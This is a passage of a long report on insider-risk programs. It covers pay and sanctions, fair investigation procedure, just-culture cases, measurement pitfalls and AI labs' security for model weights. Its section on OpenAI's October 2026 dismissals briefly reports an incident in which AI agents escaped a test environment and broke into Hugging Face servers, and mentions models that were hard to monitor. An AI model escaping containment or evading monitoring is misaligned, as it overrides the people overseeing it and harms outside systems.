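Higher pay has a limited effect on insiders who want money. Chen and Sandino compared stores and found less theft where wages were higher than those for similar jobs in the same area, after allowing for differences in staff and monitoring, according to Security Magazine. Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* reports that the reduction in theft covered nearly 40 percent of the cost of the higher wages. The finding doesn't carry over to casinos and jewelry stores, where one theft can be worth a fortune, according to strategy+business. The same is probably true of a company whose most valuable secret fits on a USB drive.

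Advocates of support can reasonably reply that few of the insiders in the British review had joined intending to abuse their access, so in most cases the employer had time to influence them. Motives can also be mixed, so a person with debts may turn down a stranger's offer while the job is going well but accept it after a humiliating review. Even if support never changes a spy's mind, it may affect whether a coworker who notices papers leaving the building reports it.

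Nguyen, Allen and Parsons (2023), in *Advancing an Organizational Health Perspective for Insider Threat Prevention and Management*, use research on extremism to discuss insiders motivated by ideology. They cite evidence that social exclusion can encourage radical intentions, and a Facebook campaign in which personal stories and offers of help countered extremist views better than warnings about the consequences. This research suggests that ideological people sometimes respond to kindness, although the campaign addressed extremists on Facebook, not employees with access to secrets.

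None of these replies deals with a committed agent who took the job to steal. Deterrence also works poorly if a foreign government has promised the agent money and a safe place to live. The practical defense is to limit what any one employee can reach and copy, which works regardless of what the employee thinks of the company.

### The case for firm sanctions

Punishment can reduce insider incidents even if it doesn't improve anyone's character. Dismissal takes away a proven thief's access, which support does not. Sanctions also show other employees that a rule is enforced. Liu's survey suggests that sanctions have the most influence on employees who feel little commitment to the company, whom a supportive culture has failed to win over.

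Fairness can also require discipline. In PERSEREC's focus groups, employees resented seeing senior people escape discipline. A company that overlooks its best salesperson's theft of customer lists to keep the atmosphere pleasant is unfair to every honest employee. Both theories support consistent enforcement, because it makes punishment more certain and procedures fairer.

The case for punishing deliberate harm reliably and fairly quickly is much stronger than the case for punishing everything harshly. Survey results on severe punishment are mixed, and most of the surveys don't measure how many reports it discourages.

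### Pairing controls with support

Neither support nor punishment has been shown to prevent serious incidents on its own, so some researchers recommend "balanced" bundles. Each bundle pairs a control with a supportive practice that should offset the control's side effects.

The standard example is pairing monitoring with more autonomy. The pump manufacturer could start logging every bulk download of drawings and, in the same month, let engineers set their own hours and give them more say over how they run their projects. It could also show them their own download records and let them add a reason to any entry. Colin could then have typed "supplier package" beside 1,600 of his drawings, and the hub would have had only 300 to ask about. The engineers would lose some privacy but gain some control over their work, and may be less likely to see the logging as an accusation. Thiel's finding about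 fairness gives this idea some support.

A second approach combines sanctions with a confidential way to raise grievances. In theory, people with a fair way to complain have less reason to get even. In interviews published in 1987, 16 retired garment workers said they had often felt badly treated but had rarely responded by stealing or breaking rules. They put up with it or went to the boss or their union, which had done much to make procedures fair. Their accounts fit the theory, but the recollections of 16 people are weak evidence.

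The third requires investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, as the hub did when it asked who had requested Colin's drawings.

No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these bundles reduces insider incidents. A company could run a modest version of the restaurant study by introducing the new logging in all its engineering offices at once and adding the extra autonomy in a randomly chosen half for the first six months. Thefts would be too rare to compare, but the company could compare unexplained bulk downloads, resignations and self-reported mistakes, and learn whether the autonomy made the monitoring easier to accept. The bundle fails if the company announces support but doesn't provide it. Engineers who hear about their new autonomy in the same email as the new logging, and then find that every change to their hours still needs three signatures, will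 probably trust the company less than if it had announced the logging alone.

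## Fair procedure and protection against misuse

An insider-risk program gives a few people the power to read a colleague's email and help end that person's career. Some of them will be tempted to use this power against someone they dislike, and they may believe the person deserves it. Written rules are a better safeguard than good intentions because an outsider can later check whether the program followed them.

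Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, which makes many of these rules voluntary there. British employers have less freedom. Under the code of practice from Acas, the state's employment conciliation service, they should tell an employee the allegation, listen to the answer and offer an appeal. An employment tribunal can increase an award by up to 25 percent if the employer unreasonably ignored the code.

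### From suspicion to appeal

The pump manufacturer could open a case only when a report or record describes a specific act that, if confirmed, would break a named rule or endanger a person or an important asset, and a first check hasn't explained it. Colin's 300 unexplained drawings meet this threshold, but his silence in meetings doesn't. The company should also list acts that never justify a case by themselves, such as filing a grievance, criticizing an executive or contacting a regulator. An executive who wants the hub to investigate a critic then has to name an act in writing before anyone opens the critic's mailbox. A strict threshold could give a real thief more time, so the analyst should be able to preserve logs on weaker grounds than those required to read them.

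Once a case is open, the investigator should write down the most likely innocent explanation and look for evidence of it. In Colin's case, one question to the head of engineering was enough to explain 1,600 of the drawings. The file should include all evidence in the employee's favor, even if the investigator finds it unconvincing.

Someone other than the investigator should then decide the case, because an investigator who has spent weeks on a theory is badly placed to judge it. The Acas code recommends this separation in misconduct cases where practicable. In a firm with a single security officer, the finance director or an outside lawyer could decide.

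The employee should have a chance to respond before the decision. The allegation should be specific enough to answer, such as "you downloaded these 300 files over these two weekends" rather than "you mishandled data". The employee should also see the evidence, without the name of anyone whose identity the insider-risk program has promised to protect. Security staff may worry that this would warn a thief, but they can preserve the evidence and restrict access first, which inconveniences an honest employee for a few days.

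Cases also need a time limit, perhaps 30 days, which only someone outside the case team can extend. Without one, investigators who start with drawings can move on to expense claims, looking for something to justify the time they have spent. A new allegation should have to meet the threshold separately.

If the hub clears someone, it should delete what it collected, say six months after closing the case. Otherwise the next investigator may treat the old case as a reason for suspicion. But deleting everything can hide a pattern, because three weak reports about one person can mean more than any of them alone. The company could keep the original report for a year, visible only to the analyst who handles intake, and still delete the emails and personnel records.

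Employees should be able to appeal a decision against them to someone who neither investigated nor decided the case and who can reverse the outcome. The company can keep the employee's access suspended during the appeal, so an appeal adds little security risk.

### Honest mistake, recklessness or intent

A fair procedure can still end in an absurd penalty. A just culture, which the FAA's treatment of pilots' errors resembles, is meant to prevent that. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, published a decision tree for it in 1997. A simplified version for insider incidents has three questions:

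1. Did the person intend to cause harm, or to take something they knew they had no right to?
2. If not, did they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason?
3. Would a competent colleague in the same position probably have done the same?

Suppose Priya, a payroll clerk, emails a salary file to Martin Hale at a supplier instead of Martin Hall in HR. Her email program filled in the wrong address, and she reports the mistake ten minutes later. She didn't intend the error or knowingly take a risk. Two colleagues have also written to the wrong Martin this year, so others could easily make the same mistake. The company should ask the supplier to delete the file, stop the email program from suggesting outside addresses, and not discipline Priya. The response should be the same whether the file covers 40 people or 4,000, because the amount of damage was a matter of luck. If she had clicked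 past a warning that the address was outside the company, it would be harder to decide whether she had knowingly taken a risk.

Tomas, an engineer, switches off the block on USB drives to move test data to a machine on the factory floor. The approved transfer tool has been down since morning and a shift is waiting. He meant to bypass the control, but not to do harm. Whether he was reckless depends on details such as whether he used a scanned company drive or one he found in a drawer. The hub asks five other engineers, in confidence, and four admit to doing the same. Punishing only Tomas would punish him for getting caught. The company should repair the tool, tell the whole department that the shortcut has to stop, and enforce the rule from then on. If his colleagues had all waited and his supervisor had told him to wait too, a formal warning would be reasonable.

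Tomas's case also shows a weakness in the third question. A whole team can get used to a dangerous habit, so their answers may excuse him even though the habit is still dangerous.

Elena, a designer, copies 400 drawings to a personal drive two days before she resigns to join a competitor. She has renamed the files to look like holiday photos, which is strong evidence that she knew she shouldn't have them. That answers the first question, and it would hardly matter if a colleague had done the same. The company should investigate formally and consider calling the police. She should still get to respond, in case the investigator has misread something. The case would look very different if she had openly copied a dozen published drawings for her portfolio, as departing designers often do.

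### Investigations that went too far

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put monitoring software on the computers of five scientists, some of whom had complained to Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software captured images of their screens, including messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. Critics called this surveillance of whistleblowers. The FDA replied that it was looking for the source of leaks from manufacturers' confidential applications and had warned employees that it could monitor its network. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the worry about leaks was reasonable, but that officials hadn't first considered whether such intrusive monitoring was lawful. Requiring a written threshold for monitoring and a lawyer's approval would have forced officials to consider its legality before they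 began.

In 2021 Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a report accusing a Commerce Department security unit, the Investigations and Threat Management Service, of searching offices covertly and disproportionately targeting employees of Chinese descent. The unit had a legitimate purpose, because foreign governments want the department's trade and technology data. But the department's lawyers found that it lacked the legal authority for its criminal investigations, and the department abolished it that year.

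The unit had also investigated Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, after a contact at another agency reported her. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and dropped the case before trial, but the department fired her anyway. An administrative judge ruled in her favor in 2018, and the government settled in 2022 for about $1.8 million. Her appeal eventually helped, but a reasonable time limit and an early search for innocent explanations might have spared her most of those years.

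Companies have also overreached when investigating leaks. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard admitted that investigators looking for a boardroom leak had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. The chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, said the leaks were a serious problem and that she had relied on assurances that the methods were legal. The lawyer who ran the inquiry was also the company's director of ethics, so one of the people best placed to object was in charge of it.

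### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into an incident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation.

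When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On October 9 it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

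The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each of them describes different conduct:

- Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
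- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission for recruiting work, and later asked IT to remove the access, which it failed to do. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

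The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on how hard OpenAI's latest models were to monitor. They fear that such abrupt dismissals will make their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. That is plausible, but the letter is not independent evidence of how the remaining staff feel.

If Wang's account is complete, the just-culture test would treat the opened email as an honest mistake, and dismissing her for it would teach others not to report theirs. But OpenAI says there were several violations, and it may have legal and privacy reasons for not describing them. The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear. Both sides could be partly right, since a general policy on confidential information can be clear while the exceptions for an outside investigator are still changing. Dated copies of the policies would help settle this. The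 published accounts leave other questions about the procedure open too:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which rule did each person break? | OpenAI mentions policies on sensitive information but doesn't identify them |
| What prompted the investigation? | No explanation |
| Did different people investigate and decide? | Unknown; Korbak says the head of safety was in the meeting where he learned he had lost the company's trust |
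| Could each person respond before the decision? | Unclear; the three say nobody asked them about a rumored allegation over a board-level memo, and OpenAI hasn't said it played any part |
| Had colleagues done the same without punishment? | The three say they followed the norms of the time; OpenAI has given no comparison |
| Was there an appeal? | Unknown; the three wrote to the oversight bodies after losing their jobs |

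The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner from OpenAI, in 2024, raised a related question about how the company chooses penalties. Officially, he was fired mainly for sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. By his account, in the essay *openai 8 the right to warn*, the company told him that it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about security. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, the company punished him more harshly for sharing the document because he had written a memo that deserved no penalty. A written record of how OpenAI had treated similar leaks would make this easier to detect.

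The 2026 dispute soon became part of a wider argument about oversight. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-regulation, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't a neutral observer. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

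The three had also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Neither account is evidence that the firings caused the restrictions.

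### Letting an outsider read the files

An independent auditor with access to the case files could answer most of the questions in the table without publishing anyone's email. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss internal audit, which checks an organization's controls and reports directly to its board. They focus on catastrophic risks from AI, but an insider-risk program faces similar choices. Using a company's own auditors exposes less sensitive information than hiring an outside firm, but they may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, where a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

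The auditor of an insider-risk program shouldn't report to the security chief or general counsel who oversees it. Audits also have to happen before case records are deleted. If the company deletes cleared cases after six months, an auditor who comes twice a year can review them in time. If the hub closed 30 cases in that period and mishandled three, an auditor who reads 15 at random has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one mishandled case. At a small company, the auditor can read every case.

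An analyst might look through an ex-partner's messages without opening a case, which leaves nothing in the case files for an auditor to find. The auditor can catch this by comparing the log of mailbox searches with the list of approved cases. Any search without a matching case needs an explanation, even if the analyst found nothing and told nobody.

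## Measuring whether a program works

INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) describes an informal survey of practitioners in which only 32 percent said they could determine how effective their insider-risk program was. More than half were still working on it, and the rest didn't know where to start. One respondent hoped that training was keeping people out of trouble, but added that "we've had no reports". A lack of reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that people aren't reporting problems.

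### Activity, process and outcome

An activity measure counts what the program does, such as how many employees it trains or how many cases it opens. A process measure shows how well the program does that work, such as how long a report waits for its first review or what share of reports end with an offer of help. An outcome measure counts the incidents the program is supposed to prevent and the losses they cause.

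Suppose the hub at the pump manufacturer trained 870 of 900 employees last year, opened 12 cases, reviewed a typical report within two days and learned of one theft of drawings. Only the theft is an outcome, and the count of one could be low or high by luck.

Programs often report activity because it is easy to count and they control it. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019), a slide deck, reproduces seven metrics meant to prove a program's value. Five of them count activity, such as cases opened, requests for information and referrals to the police. The closest to an outcome is the number of documents the program stopped from leaving. ExecutiveGov reported that William Lietzau, then director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said the Defense Department was seeing the effectiveness of its expanded programs,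 but the article's only figure was also a measure of activity, an increase of 4.85 million completed courses in a year. Maturity scores don't measure outcomes either, because they grade a program's practices.

Some measures can do harm. INSA suggests telling the board how many employees the program referred to an employee assistance program. *Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Programme* (Trzeciak, 2024) counts an increase in these referrals as a sign of better prevention. A hub that must show an increase every year has a reason to push people into counseling they don't want. It could count managers' offers of help instead.

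Trzeciak also treats a fall in detected incidents as a success for prevention, and a rise in reports to the program as a success for detection. He expects a new program to detect a lot and an older one to detect less, because prevention has begun to work. Each interpretation is plausible, but together they let a manager claim success whether the numbers rise or fall. The manager should write down in advance which results would count against the program.

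### Better detection can look like more harm

A company can count only the insider incidents it finds. Suppose it has 20 a year and finds 40 percent of them, so it records 8. It then starts a program that reduces the true number to 14. But the program also persuades people to report and improves the logs, so the company now finds 70 percent and records about 10. Executives see an increase of nearly a quarter, even though the true number fell by 30 percent.

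The opposite error is more dangerous. If a harsh program makes people resentful and afraid to report, incidents could rise to 24 while the share the company finds falls to 25 percent.

| | True incidents | Share found | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| A program that works and encourages reports | 14 | 70% | 9.8 |
| A program that scares people into silence | 24 | 25% | 6 |

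An executive who looked only at recorded incidents would keep the third program and cancel the second.

One way around this is to measure harm discovered without the program's help. Greenberg measured missing stock at the three factories, a measure that didn't depend on anyone reporting a thief. A company can separately count the incidents it learns about from customers, competitors, the police or routine stock checks. This count falls if there are fewer incidents or if the hub finds them first, and either is an improvement.

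### Rare incidents and lucky years

When serious incidents are rare, even a perfect count of them is weak evidence of whether a program works. Suppose a firm averages two a year, and they happen independently. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, it will have no incidents in 13.5 percent of years and exactly one in 27.1 percent. So even without a program, the firm will have one or none in about 41 percent of years.

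Companies often start a program after a bad year, which makes this worse. If the same firm starts one after a year with four incidents, it has an 86 percent chance of having fewer the next year even if the program does nothing, and the manager will probably get credit for the drop.

Comparing many firms over many years gets around luck. The usual formula for the number needed is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

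Here n is the number of firm-years in each group (a firm-year is one company observed for one year), and λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly incident rates without and with the program. For the customary 5 percent significance test and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If the program halves the rate from two incidents a year to one, n is 7.84 × 3 / 1, or about 24 firm-years per group.

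| Incidents a year without a program | Effect of the program | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Halves them | 24 |
| 2 | Cuts them by a quarter | 110 |
| 0.2 (one every five years) | Halves them | 236 |

A single firm would need 24 years of data from before the program and 24 from after, and it would probably change too much in that time for a fair comparison. With 24 firms in each group, one year would be enough. But the formula assumes that the firms are otherwise alike and find every serious incident. If both groups found only half of their serious incidents, each would need 48 firm-years instead of 24. If the program itself changed the share of incidents that firms found, the comparison would be biased, and adding more firms would not correct it.

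### What the industry figures measure

The $17.4 million average annual cost and 81 days to containment that CISA cites come from a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025), the survey covered 8,306 IT and security staff at 349 organizations. DTEX, which sells software that monitors employees' behavior, paid for the survey. A newer edition, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), had already come out when CISA revised its guide. It gives an average cost of $19.5 million and 67 days to containment, based on 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations.

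The survey included only organizations that had experienced at least one material insider incident, so it excluded any company whose program had achieved the best possible result by preventing them all.

The costs are also estimates. For Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022), an edition linked to another security company, Proofpoint, people at each organization marked their best guess for each cost on a line between a lower and an upper limit. They supplied no accounting records. The guesses covered four weeks, and the institute scaled them up to a year. The organizations averaged about 24 incidents a year, so a typical four-week period would have included about two. The institute warns that its sampling isn't scientific, which rules out a margin of error, and that the sample probably leans toward companies with more mature programs.

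Some of the results are hard to believe. In the 2026 edition, organizations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, or at least $17,800 per employee. Those with more than 75,000 employees spent $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. The small organizations may have been unusually rich or unlucky, but a pump manufacturer with 900 employees would be unwise to use either figure in a budget request.

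The totals include what organizations spend on monitoring, investigations and security software. Technology was 30 percent of the cost in the 2026 edition, up from 21 percent in 2022. A company that buys monitoring software can therefore raise its "cost of insider risk" even if the software prevents several thefts.

Containment time is no better a test of a program. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), a press release, argues that faster containment dramatically lowers costs, citing yearly costs of $14.2 million where containment took under 30 days and $21.9 million where it took over 90. But a complicated theft takes longer to contain than a misdirected email and would cost more anyway. Average containment time also falls when a program starts recording small incidents. If a company has ten incidents that take 90 days each and begins to count ten more that take 10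 days each, its average falls to 50 days, even though it contains nothing faster.

DTEX's press release says that dedicated programs prevented an average of seven incidents each in 2025 and avoided $8.2 million in costs. The headline on the download page for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) is that the return on such programs "is Now Proven". But DTEX (2026) explains in a summary that the figure of seven comes from respondents with programs, who were often estimating what their own work had prevented. The figures also imply that each avoided incident would have cost about $1.2 million, roughly 50% more than the average actual incident. INSA, however, gives the number of incidents prevented as an example of something metrics can't prove.

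Ponemon (2026), the institute's founder, is more pessimistic than its sponsor. He writes in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* that organizations are not making progress in reducing the cost or frequency of insider threats, and notes that the share with more than 20 incidents a year rose from 57 to 68 percent in one year. But the share was already 67 percent in the 2022 edition, so the rise may reflect who answered the survey more than any change in insider incidents. None of these results can show whether programs work, because the survey doesn't compare similar companies with and without a program.

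Other surveys disagree even on how common incidents are. PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026) found that 33 percent of the clients it surveyed had an insider incident in the past 12 months. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* reports 90 percent for the same period, based on a survey by a company that sells AI tools for insider-threat teams. Differences in who was surveyed and how an incident was defined probably explain much of the gap.

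*Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) charts a longer series of surveys, from 2004 to 2018, in which the share of organizations with an insider incident shows no clear trend. It began at 41 percent, ended at 45 percent and stayed between 34 and 55 percent. During those years, the federal government made programs compulsory for many agencies. The series is only weak evidence that programs don't work, because companies may have become better at finding incidents.

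These averages can also distort a manager's estimate of return on investment. Trzeciak warns that before a program starts, such estimates rest almost entirely on conjecture. For a running program, he suggests multiplying the number of incidents that led to action by the average loss. At Ponemon's average of $742,125 per malicious incident, a hub that acted on ten more cases could claim another $7.4 million in savings, even if nobody in those cases would have taken anything.

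### What federal auditors found

Government auditors have better access than survey firms, but they mostly check whether agencies follow the rules. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) examined the insider threat program at the Energy Department, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons. More than eight years after starting the program, the department had not met 7 of the 26 federal minimum standards.

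The department couldn't fully verify that cleared employees had completed their training, partly because many contractors kept their own records. It didn't know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it couldn't say what share of them it monitored. Earlier reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. NASA had been providing technical help but ended its review early because the department had made so little progress on NASA's advice. One cause was that two offices with separate reporting lines ran the program.

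GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations by spring 2026, four of them mainly because the department had rewritten the order that governs the program. The new order puts the central hub under the program's senior official, for instance. This should help, but a clearer order isn't evidence that the hub works better or that fewer people cause harm. The DOE Office of Inspector General also inspected the hub in *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), which examined whether the department ran a single center for assessing insider threats and made six more recommendations.

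The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) measured how well hubs passed incidents to the Defense Department's central analysis center. It reviewed 215 incidents from hubs in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and two defense agencies. The hubs should have reported 200 of these to the center but failed to report 85. The other 115 reports took from one day to more than two years. Nobody regularly checked whether hubs reported, and there was no deadline. Tracking reports this way is a good process measure, and a company could copy it by checking how many of the HR complaints and security alerts that should have reached its hub did.

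None of these audits measured whether a program had reduced incidents or losses, although the Energy Department is one of the few organizations large enough to try. The department reported about 250 incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. To detect a practice that halves incidents, a study needs about 47 expected incidents in the comparison group, regardless of how many sites or years they come from. If half the department's sites had adopted a new practice a year before the rest, the other half might have had 50 serious incidents in that year. Because sites differ, a reliable answer would probably have taken several years. But the department's program then produced no annual report until the one for 2022.

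Outside checks may become rarer. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*, inspectors general at cabinet departments are issuing fewer audits as their staffs shrink.

### Better ways to evaluate a program

There appears to be no published controlled study comparing offices or companies that were given a complete insider-risk program with others that had none. INSA's paper on measuring effectiveness cites no such study. Researchers have tested only parts of programs, such as phishing training and the theft-monitoring software in restaurants.

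A company with several offices could run a small randomized trial by staggering the rollout. Suppose a company with eight offices turns on the same logging in all of them and waits six months to learn what is normal. It then draws lots for the order and starts the reporting channel, the hub and the manager training in two offices each quarter. During the first three quarters of the rollout, it can compare offices that have the program with offices still waiting. A company-wide pay freeze or round of layoffs would affect both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the program.

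The analyst who counts unexplained bulk downloads shouldn't know which offices have started the program. The company could also measure resignations and how quickly people report a misdirected email. With eight offices, it can detect only large effects, and staff in different offices will talk to one another. The company must still act on a serious threat in an office that hasn't started. A cleared contractor can't delay anything the rules require, but it could still stagger optional parts, such as training managers in difficult conversations.

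Planted tests measure detection directly. For example, a volunteer engineer copies 300 drawings without giving a reason, and only the internal auditor and a lawyer know it is a test. In half of the tests, the volunteer's manager should have an innocent explanation ready, so that the tests also measure whether the hub can clear people. The company should never plant a report about an employee who hasn't agreed to it, because even a false suspicion that lasts a day can damage someone's reputation.

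These tests can also correct for detection bias. If the hub catches 35 of 50 staged downloads, its detection rate is about 70 percent. Dividing the 10 incidents it recorded by 0.7 gives about 14 real ones. But the detection rate could be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent, which would mean 12 to 18 real incidents. With only ten tests and seven catches, the range would be 11 to 29. These incident estimates may all be too low, because a real thief tries harder to hide than a volunteer does.

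Exercises are a cheaper way to test a program. Trzeciak recommends tabletop exercises, in which the team talks through an imaginary incident, as well as mock incidents and penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to get past the controls. For example, the hub might spend an hour on an engineer who has copied drawings and resigns at six on a Friday evening, while the one executive who can suspend accounts is on a plane. If nobody knows who the executive's deputy is, the exercise has already been useful. But an exercise like this can't show whether a program deters theft or helps people in trouble, because it doesn't involve a real case.

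Firms could pool their data to get the firm-years that no single company has. In the example of two incidents a year, one year of data could be enough if 48 similar firms shared their counts and half of them had a program. The firms would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and record their headcounts and how each incident came to light. A neutral body would have to hold the data, as NASA does for pilots' reports. The comparison would be weaker than a randomized trial, because firms that choose to have a program differ from those that don't.

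When organizations pool incident data, the count can rise because reporting improves, even if no more incidents occur. If the Defense Department's audited hubs had reported every incident they should have, the central count would have risen from 115 to 200, an increase of 74 percent.

A staff survey can reveal problems that incident counts miss. An outside firm could ask employees whether they know where to report a concern, whether they would expect fair treatment if somebody reported them, and whether they saw something serious in the past year and kept quiet. The third question is more useful than asking whether they would report a colleague, because it asks about past behavior and people are too optimistic about what they would do. With 300 answers from a workforce of 900, a change of three points from one year to the next could easily be due to chance. It is also worth separately interviewing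 employees the hub has cleared.

### A small set of measures and how to game them

INSA lists 19 possible metrics, many of them for weekly review. A company with a small hub could manage with six, reported once or twice a year.

| Measure | How a program could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to first review | Open every report at once and mark it "reviewed" | An auditor reads a random sample |
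| Share of reports closed with an explanation, help or a sanction | Record an emailed helpline number as "help" | Ask the managers what they offered |
| Staged incidents caught, and innocent ones cleared | Choose easy tests, or warn the team | The auditor designs the tests and keeps the dates secret |
| Serious incidents first discovered by outsiders | Relabel them as external attacks | Somebody outside the hub classifies them |
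| Mistakes employees report themselves, and how quickly | Set each team a quota, which produces trivial reports | Count only exposures of sensitive data |
| Employees who expect fair treatment if reported | Let managers hand out the survey and collect it | An outside firm runs it anonymously |

The list leaves out the number of cases opened and the money saved because the hub can inflate both figures to look more active. It also leaves out training completion, which cleared contractors need to record for compliance but which doesn't show whether the program works.

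The measures are more useful together. If employees report more of their own mistakes and outsiders discover fewer incidents, the program is probably improving, even if total recorded incidents rise. If recorded incidents fall while fewer employees expect fair treatment, the company should suspect that people have stopped talking to the hub. It should also avoid tying bonuses to these numbers. In a fictional example from INSA, cases take less time to resolve, referrals rise by 45 percent, and the manager uses both figures to ask the board for more money. The request may be reasonable, but the manager could have justified it just as easily with longer resolution times.

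## What AI companies have built and disclosed

Frontier AI companies have published little about their insider-risk programs, and apparently no figures that would show whether the programs work. Outsiders have to rely on public promises, job advertisements, the companies' own descriptions of their security and a few court cases. A job advertisement shows only that a company meant to hire someone. The court cases are better evidence of practice, but they mostly involve things that went wrong.

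### What a thief could take

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The files are large, so copying them over a network takes time, which gives the company a chance to notice. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which would take about 56 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, copying would take about 23 days. But the same files fit on a portable drive, so the limit doesn't stop someone who can plug one into a machine with access to the weights.

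Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because some can be explained in a sentence. An engineer who hears in a meeting why the last training run failed, or what unreleased systems are planned, can take that knowledge to a competitor without copying anything. A company can therefore protect its weights largely with technical controls, but protecting its methods depends more on how many people know them and whether those people want to keep them secret.

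### OpenAI's promises and job advertisements

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs require it, and to set up a strong program for detecting insider threats. The commitments set no deadline for these measures and didn't assign anyone to check them.

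OpenAI has since advertised for insider-risk investigators, and its job descriptions link the work to the White House commitments. The investigators look into suspicious activity by people with access and work with legal and HR staff, who also belong to a typical hub. The advertisements are about detection, but the program may also help troubled employees, since a company would usually hire for that through HR.

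OpenAI described some of its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Access to sensitive resources such as weights can require approval from more than one person and can expire after a set time. The company also restricts traffic leaving its research systems. These details are more informative than a promise, but they come from the company itself.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its rules further, requiring fingerprint scans to enter some rooms and allowing staff to discuss certain projects only with colleagues who had been told about them. Such secrecy protects training methods but makes it harder for colleagues to notice a problem, because an engineer who doesn't know a project exists can't tell whether a coworker should be opening its files.

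### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic has disclosed more than its competitors about which insiders its security is meant to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections it applies as its models become more dangerous. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them.

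Anthropic's report on the change describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorize access to the model weights, and only approved software can run on employees' computers. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so it has time to stop a theft. Again, this is the company's own account of its practices.

Anthropic had revised the policy eight days before the activation. In a footnote to the new version, it excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the scope of ASL-3 and committed to address only "basic insider risk". It defined basic insider risk as the risk from insiders who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore requires protection against a salesperson who tries to steal a model, but not necessarily against an engineer who works with the weights every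 day.

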